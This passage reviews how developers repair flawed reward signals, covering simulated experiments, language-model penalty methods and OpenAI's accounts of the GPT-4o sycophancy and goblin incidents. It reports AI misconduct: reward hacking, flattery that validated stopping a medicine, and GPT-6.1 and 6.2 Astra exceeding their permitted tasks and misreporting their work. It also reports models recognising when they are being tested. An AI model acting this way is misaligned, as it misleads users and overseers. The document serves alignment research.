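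Other flaws persist because the old pairs lack the right contrast. One example is the strong penalty on sustainability in Community Alignment. About three quarters of the raters identified as politically centrist or left-leaning, so general hostility to environmental concerns is unlikely to explain it. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the user's request. A policy could still learn to avoid the subject everywhere, even when someone asks for an eco-friendly holiday.

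Deleting the relevant pairs would remove the penalty but wouldn't show how much people value advice about sustainability when it is useful. Reversing the labels would reward irrelevant remarks. To learn the difference between useful advice and irrelevant remarks, the policy needs prompts where sustainability matters, each with a response that addresses it, one that doesn't, and a judgement about which is better.

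How developers generate responses determines which contrasts raters see. Raters for Community Alignment and another dataset, PRISM, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question at all. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses intended to express different values, so they differed more in the substance of their advice. Movva and colleagues found these differences without looking at any labels, so a team can check whether its new pairs contain the contrast it needs before asking anyone to judge them.

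## Experiments that compare repairing a reward with learning from new preferences

Developers who can't score a flaw themselves can ask for new comparisons and still keep the old reward. Preference-Based Reward Repair does this by learning a correction to the flawed reward from new preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who also analysed the method theoretically, ran experiments to test whether it takes fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

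### Learning a correction from comparisons

In each round, the method compares runs of the current policy with runs of a baseline policy, which might imitate a few human demonstrations, and fits the correction with its three-term loss. Write $r_0$ for the flawed reward and $g$ for the correction, and let $r_0(\tau)$ and $g(\tau)$ be their totals over a run $\tau$. The comparisons fall into a set $D^+$ that $r_0$ ranks correctly and a set $D^-$ that it ranks wrongly. With $\tau_w$ for the preferred run and $\tau_l$ for the other, the method chooses $g$ to minimise

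$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}(r_0+g) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_w)^2+g(\tau_l)^2\big] \;+\; \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_w)^2$$

The first term fits the preferences, the second protects pairs that the old reward already ranked correctly, and the third encourages corrections that lower the worse run's score.

Suppose the flawed reward gives the better run 3 points and the worse run 5. Adding 3 to the better run or subtracting 3 from the worse run puts the better run ahead by 1. Both changes fit the label equally well, but the third term penalises only the increase.

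If the correction raises the baseline policy's scores, the new policy will tend to copy the baseline, which may not be very good. If it instead lowers the score of the bad behaviour, behaviours that nobody has compared keep their old scores, and the new policy may try one of those.

### Results on four flawed rewards

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks from an existing set of reward-hacking problems.

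| Task | Flaw in the reward | What the policy learns to do | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set lockdown rules in a pandemic | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict rules when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Give insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Control self-driving cars joining a highway | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Blocks the on-ramp so that highway traffic stays fast | 361 |
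| Water tomatoes in a small gridworld | Pays for visiting a sprinkler that makes tomatoes look watered | Stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

No person judged these comparisons. A program sampled each label from the Bradley-Terry model using the true reward, which the learning methods couldn't see.

The main alternative learned a reward from scratch by training several reward networks and collecting preferences on the pairs where they disagreed most. The researchers also gave it runs from the baseline policy, so that it had the same source of reasonable behaviour. A variant penalised the policy for straying from the baseline. Two more alternatives kept the flawed reward and learned a correction with the ordinary preference loss, one of them with the same penalty. The remaining method trained on the flawed reward with the penalty and used no new preferences. The researchers tuned this penalty using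 the true reward, an advantage real developers wouldn't have.

After two updates to the reward, the repair method outperformed every alternative on three of the four tasks and tied with learning from scratch on the traffic task. By the end of training, it matched or beat every alternative on all four. It always outperformed the baseline policy.

The original results averaged only three random seeds. The researchers later ran six more and compared averages that left out the two best and two worst runs. On every task except traffic, the repair method beat each alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round. With several rounds to choose from, this standard is fairly easy to meet, but no alternative significantly beat the repair method after the first round of preferences.

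The repair method also improved more steadily. Learning from scratch sometimes got worse as preferences accumulated, because a small change to the reward could change the policy a lot. In the gridworld, after about 1,800 comparisons, the training data included many pairs in which the preferred run visited more tomatoes. The learned reward function then rewarded the agent for entering any square with a tomato, although the true reward counts only the first visit. The resulting policy stayed on one tomato square.

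Even with fewer preferences, two rounds of the pandemic task take 12,482 comparisons of entire simulated pandemics, because in each round the method pairs each of 79 runs from one policy with each of 79 runs from the other. Having a person rank the 158 runs instead would take far less work, but the experiments did not test that.

The method also needs the old reward to contain some useful information. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the gridworld reward with a random neural network, the method didn't recover near-optimal behaviour, and they suggest learning from scratch in such cases. The method still worked with slightly noisier labels in the gridworld, but it did worse when the researchers doubled the noise parameter. With that much noise, a pair that the program would have labelled correctly 90% of the time gets the correct label only 75% of the time.

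The researchers tested the repaired rewards by using them to train new policies on the pandemic, glucose and traffic tasks. These policies performed close to the optimum. Longer training gave similar or better results on the traffic and pandemic tasks, but performance on the glucose task eventually fell, evidently because the repaired reward still had a flaw that shorter training hadn't exposed. The researchers advise training a new policy for about as long as the policies used during the repair. A team that wants to train for longer would need to test the reward again.

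### The loss and the choice of comparisons

The advantage comes partly from the three-term loss, not only from keeping the old reward. When the researchers replaced that loss with the ordinary preference loss, the same method became less stable and performed worse on all four tasks. In the gridworld, the baseline policy watered only three tomatoes. The ordinary loss raised the reward for visiting those three, and the new policy visited only those tomatoes.

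The three-term loss wasn't enough by itself either. Even with this loss, the other methods that correct an existing reward needed more data than the repair method on every task except traffic. The difference was in which runs they compared. The repair method always compares runs from the current policy with runs from the baseline policy. Replacing half of these comparisons with pairs of runs from the current policy slowed early progress on the gridworld and pandemic tasks, but eventually gave better results on the pandemic task.

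A randomly initialised baseline policy worked about as well as a good one, apparently because it visited situations that the current policy avoided. This is encouraging for developers who have no safe policy to start from, but the result may not carry over from simulators to language models. A chatbot with random weights produces gibberish, and comparing an answer with gibberish does little to show whether the answer is padded.

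The loss can also stop a repair too early. Suppose the first correction moves the policy from a bad option to a fairly good one that beats the baseline. If the original reward already ranks that option above the baseline, the loss discourages further changes. The policy may then never try the best option if the original reward gives it a low score. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a small example where this happens. Their experiments left out the optimistic exploration that is meant to prevent it.

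### Residual reward modelling

One of the alternatives that performed poorly in those experiments had worked well elsewhere. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, also add a learned correction to an existing reward, but they use the ordinary preference loss and compare short clips of the current policy's behaviour. Their correction has the form

$$r(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + g\big(s,a,r_0(s,a)\big)$$

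where $s$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings and $a$ is its action. The correction network receives the old reward as an input, so it can learn to treat high and low old scores differently. A limit on its output keeps the correction between −1 and 1, and the researchers rescale the old reward to a similar size.

They tested this on eight simulated robot tasks, with ten seeds each. The old reward was a rough one written by a person, one written by GPT-5, or one learned from demonstrations. All three versions outperformed PEBBLE, a standard method that learns a reward from scratch. When they cut the number of comparisons on the standard schedule from 5,000 to 500, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the versions that started from a human-written or GPT-5 reward stayed at 85% or above.

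Correcting an existing reward also worked better than learning from scratch when some labels were wrong. On a task where a robot presses a button, with 10% of the labels wrong, the method that learned from scratch succeeded 16% of the time and the method that corrected the human-written reward succeeded 99% of the time. With 15% of the labels wrong, the success rates were 2% and 46%.

Cao and colleagues compared retraining a reward model with adding a correction to it. They started with a reward learned from demonstrations. When they continued training it on preferences, the robot's success rate on the button task levelled off at 20%. When they left it unchanged and trained a separate correction to add to it, the success rate reached 100%. They attribute the difference to switching loss functions partway through training, which can destabilise a network. A chatbot's reward model normally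 learns from preferences in both initial training and retraining, so continued training may cause less trouble. In the retraining experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, the reward models lost little general accuracy.

Cao and colleagues also ran a small test in which five volunteers made 400 comparisons between clips of a robot opening a window. The corrected reward led to faster learning than PEBBLE. However, the interface showed each clip's cumulative reward as a guide, so the volunteers' judgements weren't entirely independent.

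Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the method's failure in their gridworld to how it collects comparisons. Under the flawed reward, all of the agent's runs head to the sprinkler. Some pass more tomatoes than others, so the preferences raise the reward for the few tomatoes on the route. The next policy goes to the same area, so nobody ever compares its runs with one that visits the other tomatoes. In the robot tasks, the arm generally moved towards its goal under the old rewards, so people had useful runs to compare.

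This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. When Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of an old reward, so that it favoured the wrong behaviour, their robot still learned the task perfectly. Their robot experiments also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and compared short clips instead of whole runs, so several things differed at once.

In both sets of experiments, the methods that started from scratch also learned an explicit reward. The results therefore support reusing an existing reward, but they don't show that an explicit reward is easier to repair than a policy trained with DPO. None of the tasks involved a language model, and in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments the flawed rewards were formulas written by hand. A flaw in a chatbot's reward model may be spread across many weights and depend on the prompt, which could make it harder to correct with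 a small added term.

### Changing the reward while a language model trains

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested a related approach on a language model. Their method, Dynalize, keeps a reward model trained on human preferences and adds penalties during policy training. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses and their scores. It looks for undesirable habits among the responses that training is reinforcing and can propose one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every response for the listed habits. The reward becomes

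$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of listed habits in } y)$$

If none of the sampled responses shows a habit any more, the method removes its penalty. It requires no new human preferences.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reply to counselling patients and to write short stories. They used external benchmarks to judge whether quality had really improved.

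| Task and benchmark | Reward model alone, best | Reward model alone, final | With penalties, best | With penalties, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval) | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench Creative Writing) | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell from their peaks. About 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The penalties reduced the decline in quality and raised the best score.

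The researchers also retrained the reward model on the habits that Dynalize had found. Training on the new reward model alone still led to reward hacking, and adding the changing penalties still improved performance. The penalties had an advantage because they could change as new habits appeared, while the retrained reward model stayed fixed. A fairer test would retrain the reward model as often as the penalties changed. The result suggests that a single retraining, even on a well-chosen list of flaws, may not prevent reward hacking for long.

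### The missing comparison with a direct method

A limited literature search found no study that compared a reward-model pipeline with a direct method on the same flaw, using the same corrective data. Swamy and colleagues gave both methods the same labels, but they were teaching a model to summarise, not correcting a known flaw. *BA-DPO* (2026) distinguishes corrections in the reward model from its own correction, which models the bias inside the preference loss, and a direct comparison would have to test that distinction.

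*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) comes close to this comparison. It trains a reward model to depend less on length, then uses that model either for reinforcement learning or to supply the preferences for DPO. The DPO policy trained on these preferences had a higher win rate and controlled length better than one trained with Park and colleagues' length correction. This is some evidence for correcting the reward model first. But the two policies learned from different preference signals, and the methods estimated the bias differently, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of a separate reward model.

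The four-round experiment in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* also compared putting a length correction in the reward with putting it in the loss. The loss correction did better on both quality benchmarks, with 13.1 against 12.2 on AlpacaEval and 6.8 against 6.6 on MT-Bench. But both policies were trained with DPO, so the result provides little evidence about reinforcement learning on a corrected reward.

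A decisive experiment would start with one reference model and one set of preference pairs with a known flaw, such as favoring the longer of two equally good answers 62% of the time. Researchers would train one policy through a reward model and another with DPO. They would adjust $\beta$ until both policies padded their answers about equally, so that neither had more to correct.

They would then add the same corrective pairs to both training sets and retrain both policies from the reference model. Repeating this with, for example, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 pairs would show how much new data each route needs. Another version would use no new pairs and instead give both routes the same detector for the flaw. The reward-model route would subtract the detector's score from the reward, and the DPO route would add it to the loss.

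If the reward-model route did better, the reason might be reinforcement learning itself or the reward model's ability to score fresh responses. To find out which, researchers could have the corrected reward model label fresh responses and train another policy on the labeled responses with DPO. If this policy did as well as the one trained with reinforcement learning, the scores on fresh responses would explain the advantage.

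The test prompts should include some where a long answer is better, because a repair can pass a test of average length and still make the reward model worse on those prompts. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Bu and colleagues on two such repairs, one that balanced the lengths in the data and one that gave length a separate output. Both weakened the link between length and score but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters preferred the longer response.

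The experiment should also cover a flaw that a program can't count, such as flattery. It should test whether the correction carries over to new wordings and subjects, since Razin and colleagues found that explicit rewards generalised better in some of these cases and implicit rewards in others. People who don't know which method produced a response should judge its quality, because an automatic judge could share the flaw being corrected.

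### Whether reoptimising removes what the flawed reward taught

Correcting a reward changes what training encourages from then on, but a policy that has already learned a bad behavior may keep it. Restarting from the reference model avoids this problem because the new policy never trains on the flawed reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues restarted their policies in every round, from the baseline policy in three tasks and from random weights in the gridworld, so their results don't show whether a policy can unlearn a bad behavior when training continues on the corrected reward.

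Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared restarting training with continuing it. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on the latest policy's responses, retrained the reward model and trained the policy again. The policy was a small Pythia model with 410 million parameters. A much larger reward model replaced human raters and served as the measure of true quality.

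Quality improved from round to round when each round restarted from the original fine-tuned model. When each round instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy exploited the reward model again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average true score never rose above zero in the last two rounds, although the reward model kept receiving new data.

Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, the same problem as in the earlier three-answer example. They also tried starting each round partway between the previous starting point and the policy trained from it. This improved the average result over the rounds but did not fix the worst runs.

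Training the reward model on the pairs from every round worked better than using only the newest pairs or a sample of all of them. Wolf and colleagues' simulated rater used the same standard throughout, so the old labels were still good evidence. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the finding that old pairs dilute a correction.

The experiment doesn't fully show whether a policy that continued training kept its flaws from the first round or learned new ones, because each retrained reward model could have flaws of its own. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy was also very weak, with $\beta$ at 0.0001, and some policies moved extremely far from the original. A chatbot trained with a stronger penalty might keep enough variety to recover. Even with restarting, which was safer, the gains shrank after three rounds, and some exploitation of the reward model remained after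 four.

*MONA* (2025) reports a more hopeful result for a method that changes an agent's training incentives to discourage multi-step reward hacking. In a simulated task called Camera Dropbox, the researchers started with a policy that always exploited the reward. Under the new incentives, the agent stopped doing so and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent learning from scratch. However, a single simulated task is weak evidence about a chatbot with many learned habits.

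Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment gives some evidence about whether a language model can unlearn a habit after its reward is corrected, because each penalty was added after the policy had begun to learn the habit, and training continued without a restart. Less common habits disappeared within a few steps of the penalty. The most common ones became much rarer but continued at low rates until the end of training. The penalty of 0.5 may have been too small to cancel the reward model's extra score for a habit in some replies, so this result doesn't necessarily show that the policy couldn't unlearn the most common habits.

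To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to train a second policy from the reference model on the final, corrected reward. If both policies showed a habit equally often, the corrected reward would probably be responsible. If only the continued policy showed it, the habit would have survived the correction. They would also have to check the model's written reasoning as well as its final answers, because Baldo and colleagues found that habits learned from the reward model spread into that reasoning, even though the reward model doesn't score it.

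## How deployed chatbots were corrected

When a flaw has already reached users, developers usually need a remedy that is faster than retraining. They can change the system prompt (the instructions given to the model before each conversation) or roll back to an earlier version of the model. Neither step changes the learned objective, so the flaw can return in the next model unless the developers also repair the training. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published accounts of two such flaws, flattery in April 2025 and a tendency to mention goblins that took the company months to trace.

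### The flattering update to GPT-4o

ChatGPT's models learn from several reward signals, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape how the trained model behaves. For each update, OpenAI tests many small changes separately, combines them into one model, and tests that model before release.

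In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, with changes to its use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. One person reported on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

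A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong. But a rating of a single answer doesn't compare it with a franker answer to the same prompt, and a flattering answer is rated by the person it flatters. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports on a Stanford study in which 11 chatbots sided with people about their personal dilemmas 49% more often than humans did. The study's 2,400 participants still preferred the flattering answers, and came away more convinced that they were right.

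An invented example shows how changes that look harmless alone can add up. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's relative score by 0.4. With one change, the flattering answer is still 0.6 behind. At $\beta=0.1$, the best policy's odds of choosing it over the frank answer are then about 1/400 of the reference model's. With all three changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and the odds are 7.4 times the reference model's. Tests of each change alone would have found almost no flattery. (OpenAI's account gives no weights, and some of its changes may not have acted through the reward at all.)

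Tests of the combined model missed the problem too. The results on fixed sets of prompts looked good, but no deployment test tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new model, and those users seemed to like it. These tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, so they were likely to miss sycophancy for the same reason the new reward signal did. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users' reactions were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

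| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| 26–27 April | Monitored early use, and by Sunday saw that the model wasn't behaving as intended |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its longer account of what went wrong |

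OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm while it prepared the rollback, but it doesn't report how much this helped. The rollback was more thorough because it took the flawed policy out of use, but it also discarded whatever the update had improved. OpenAI could roll back because it still had an earlier version that behaved better.

Repairing the objective was a separate and slower job. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to change how it collects and uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, and to refine its training to steer the model away from sycophancy. The change to feedback resembles collecting new preferences, because it calls for a different kind of evidence about what users want. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour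 problems block a launch.

Neither account describes a version of GPT-4o retrained without the thumbs signal or specifies whether OpenAI dropped the signal or reduced its weight. The case documents a diagnosis and a rollback, but not a completed patch. The diagnosis is also tentative, since OpenAI called it an early assessment and said that each change may have played a part. A stronger test would train the same update with and without the thumbs signal and compare how much the two policies flatter users, but OpenAI reports no such test.

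Later models seem to flatter less. OpenAI says that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The article also cites a study involving City University of New York and King's College London, which found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and research by the non-profit laboratory Transluce, which found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions. But these are different models, trained with many changes at once, so the improvement can't be credited to any particular repair of the reward.

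OpenAI made a more targeted correction in October 2025, when it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced undesired responses by 65% to 80%. A simple detector is unlikely to be enough to correct this sort of flaw, because a supportive answer can be right for one person and dangerous for another. The experts' judgements could have entered training as preference pairs, model answers or scoring rules, and the reported reduction doesn't show which of these would have worked best.

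### The goblin habit

OpenAI's models had begun to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. This habit was much less harmful, but OpenAI found it harder to remove. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces it to a reward for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities.

| Date | What OpenAI observed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | After the launch of GPT-5.1, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common | Measured the habit but did not find it alarming |
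| By March 2026 | The habit grew further with GPT-5.4 and was concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality | Retired the personality in mid-March |
| By late April 2026 | The reward for the Nerdy style favoured creature words, and GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew this | Removed the reward signal and filtered the training data |
| By late April 2026 | Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed goblins again | Added an instruction to the prompt |

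The Nerdy personality used a system prompt that asked for playful, enthusiastic answers. It produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as any other response. This suggested that the personality was the source, but the prompt alone might have explained it, since a model told to be playful will use odd metaphors.

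To find out whether training was responsible, OpenAI used Codex to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with either word higher. Comparing outputs for the same task avoids the problem that Fein and colleagues found with pooling different prompts.

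The audit still can't show that the word itself raised the score. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. OpenAI could have separated the two effects by rewriting answers to add or remove only the creature. He and colleagues used a similar method to test suspected biases. The distinction hardly mattered for the repair, because OpenAI removed the whole signal.

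Surprisingly, the habit also spread to other prompts, even though OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. In theory, this should have left the best answers to other prompts unchanged, but a real policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one can change its answers to others. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. For example, if mentions rose from 1 in 100 responses to 4 in 100 with the prompt, they might rise from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000 without it.

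The habit could also spread through the data, because OpenAI reuses some of its models' outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Outputs that mentioned creatures had scored well, so some of them became examples. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin", along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way.

This second route matters for any repair that changes only the reward. Supervised fine-tuning comes first, so a new model could learn the habit from the examples before any reward was applied, and deleting the Nerdy reward would not remove it. Bhalla and colleagues ran into the same problem with fan fiction.

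OpenAI therefore had to edit the data as well as the reward. Even filtering single words required some judgement. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, for example, so removing every example that mentioned an animal would have discarded good ones.

The repair came too late for GPT-5.5. Retiring the Nerdy personality had reduced how often GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins, because users could no longer select the prompt that produced most of the mentions. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI doesn't say how much of this came from the fine-tuning data and how much from rewards during GPT-5.5's own training. Laboratory experiments have also found that some habits persist after the reward is corrected.

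OpenAI relied on a prompt instruction rather than a rollback. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which tells Codex never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons and several other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. A rollback would not have helped much, because the habit had built up over several generations of models. GPT-5.4 also talked about goblins, and it was a worse model than GPT-5.5.

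OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without this instruction, for users who want the goblins back. Removing the instruction is harmless in this case, but it shows the weakness of correcting a model with a prompt. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so the correction lasts only as long as the instruction stays in place.

The case is good evidence that a team can trace a flaw to one reward signal and remove that signal. But it was an easy case, because the words were distinctive enough to find with a text search, and OpenAI had already retired the product the reward was for, so it could delete the signal without losing anything it still wanted. A team can't delete its main helpfulness reward just because that reward also gives higher scores to long answers, so it needs a more selective patch.

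OpenAI also does not report the most important result, the goblin rate for a model trained from the start without the Nerdy reward and on the filtered data. It did not train a comparison model with the reward still in place, either. Bhalla and colleagues' experiments with planted goblins are better evidence that a repair works, though they used a much smaller model.

Both of OpenAI's accounts concern reinforcement learning, so they can't show whether a direct method would have made the repair harder. OpenAI benefited partly from keeping its signals separate, and a team using DPO could have done the same by labeling each preference pair with its source, such as thumbs ratings or the Nerdy style. The team could later have deleted the pairs from one source and retrained. The audit would have been harder to reproduce with DPO. OpenAI could score old outputs with the Nerdy reward alone, while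 a policy trained by DPO on all the pairs together has a single implicit reward that mixes every source. To isolate one source, the team would have to train a separate model on that source's pairs.

### Shorter and less flattering, with more errors

OpenAI tried again to reduce flattery on 29 October 2026, when it updated GPT-6 Luna to give more concise, less flattering answers. The model had replaced an older one on ChatGPT's free and Go plans early that month. According to Tom's Guide, the update was meant to reduce compliments and encouraging phrases before the useful part of an answer, such as telling users that they have asked an excellent question.

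The updated model made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, as Infobae reports from the company's own safety document. It also did worse on OpenAI's tests of answers about health:

| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length on HealthBench | 3,361 characters | 2,970 characters |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
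| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The fall on MentalHealthBench is probably more than noise. The new version's score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old version's is similar and the two are independent, the 3.05-point difference is a little over twice its standard error. The fall on HealthBench is harder to judge without error margins. That score adjusts for length, so if the adjustment works well, shorter answers shouldn't lose points merely for covering less.

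The new version still made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August, so the update did not undo all of OpenAI's recent progress on accuracy. In an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, OpenAI had found that responses with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant.

This closely resembles the length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, in which accuracy also fell as answers got shorter, but the cause may have been different. OpenAI changed length and tone together, and neither Infobae nor Tom's Guide explains how. A new length penalty, different fine-tuning data or a new prompt could each have shortened the answers, and any of them could have affected accuracy.

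It is also hard to tell whether the update reduced flattery, as intended. Infobae cites the AI news site Mixed, which noted that OpenAI's announcement included no sample conversations and no comparison of how flattering the two versions were. OpenAI has thus published figures for the regressions and for length, but not for flattery. Research papers usually have the opposite gap. Lamparth and colleagues found that many report the intended improvement but leave out the side effects.

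### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI found another flaw before release. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to carry out long tasks with little human help, in October 2026. Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema* reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it had dropped the plan. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some respects but did not meet the company's standard for staying within its authority and telling users what work it had done.

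Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model went beyond the task it was permitted to do without checking back, and in others it did not accurately disclose its actions. OpenAI described this behaviour as more deceptive than the previous model's.

One of the improvements may be connected to the flaw. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less prone to "laziness", meaning it was less likely to slacken when a task became difficult. Jain told reporters that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. Rewarding a model for finishing hard tasks could plausibly teach it both to persist and to ignore limits that get in the way. It could also teach the model to claim success, if the grader relies on the model's own report.

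That explanation is a guess, because OpenAI's public statements don't identify a reward signal or any other cause. A limited search found no technical account of the decision from OpenAI comparable to its posts on flattery and goblins. If the guess is right, the flaw would be harder to repair than the goblin habit. OpenAI wants its models to persist, so it can't just delete the reward for persistence. It would need a reward that distinguishes cases where carrying on requires permission from cases where it doesn't.

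The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, is another sign that fixing the reward may be only part of the answer. OpenAI had reported that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its account of the model's alignment improvements covers work ranging from the pre-training data mix to how answers were graded in reinforcement learning. If pre-training data affects how well a model respects limits, patching the reward later may not fully restore that behaviour.

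OpenAI later released another model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The blogger thezvi quotes the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles the second of the two problems Jain described in GPT-6.1. Because the comparison is with GPT-6, it doesn't show how much the new model improved on the shelved model, or whether OpenAI built it by repairing the shelved model's training.

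The similar scores may also make the new model look better than it is. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that recognises a test may respect its limits only during the test. thezvi argues that alignment results will become more misleading as this awareness grows.

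## What each repair costs and how long it takes

Repairing a learned objective requires new training, unlike OpenAI's 24-hour rollback of GPT-4o. The work may include diagnosing the flaw, gathering new judgements, training a reward model, training the policy and testing for regressions.

Every repair needs diagnosis, policy training and testing. A score edit can take under a minute and adds almost nothing to that work. A loss correction or a data edit under DPO may add only a detector. Retraining a reward model adds another training run. Collecting new preferences adds the price of the judgements and the time people take to make them.

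### The price of a label

Lambert puts a human preference label at \$1 or more, sometimes above \$10, and an AI label at under a cent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of open reward models, estimates \$0.10 to \$0.70 for a human-annotated pair. A commercial buyer may pay more, because some of the annotators were the paper's own authors, who worked unpaid.

Other prices depend on the task. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) uses published rates to estimate the cost of comparing summaries. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) reports spending \$720 on 2,000 human comparisons and \$100 on about 50,000 comparisons by ChatGPT. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports paying for hate-speech labels on single TikTok comments, which are quicker to judge than pairs of long answers.

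| Source | Year | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | 2023 | \$0.67 | \$0.06 |
| *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* | 2024 | \$0.36 | \$0.002 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 2025 | \$0.10–0.70 | \$0.05 (assumed in a sample budget) |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | 2026 | \$0.083 | \$0.001 |
| Lambert | 2026 | \$1 or more | Under \$0.01 |

Human labels also take weeks to arrive. Lambert describes a typical vendor contract as lasting six weeks, with weekly batches, and says a smaller one costs about \$500,000. Much of the early data may be unusable while the buyer and the vendor refine the instructions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 annotators to produce 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week over about nine months.

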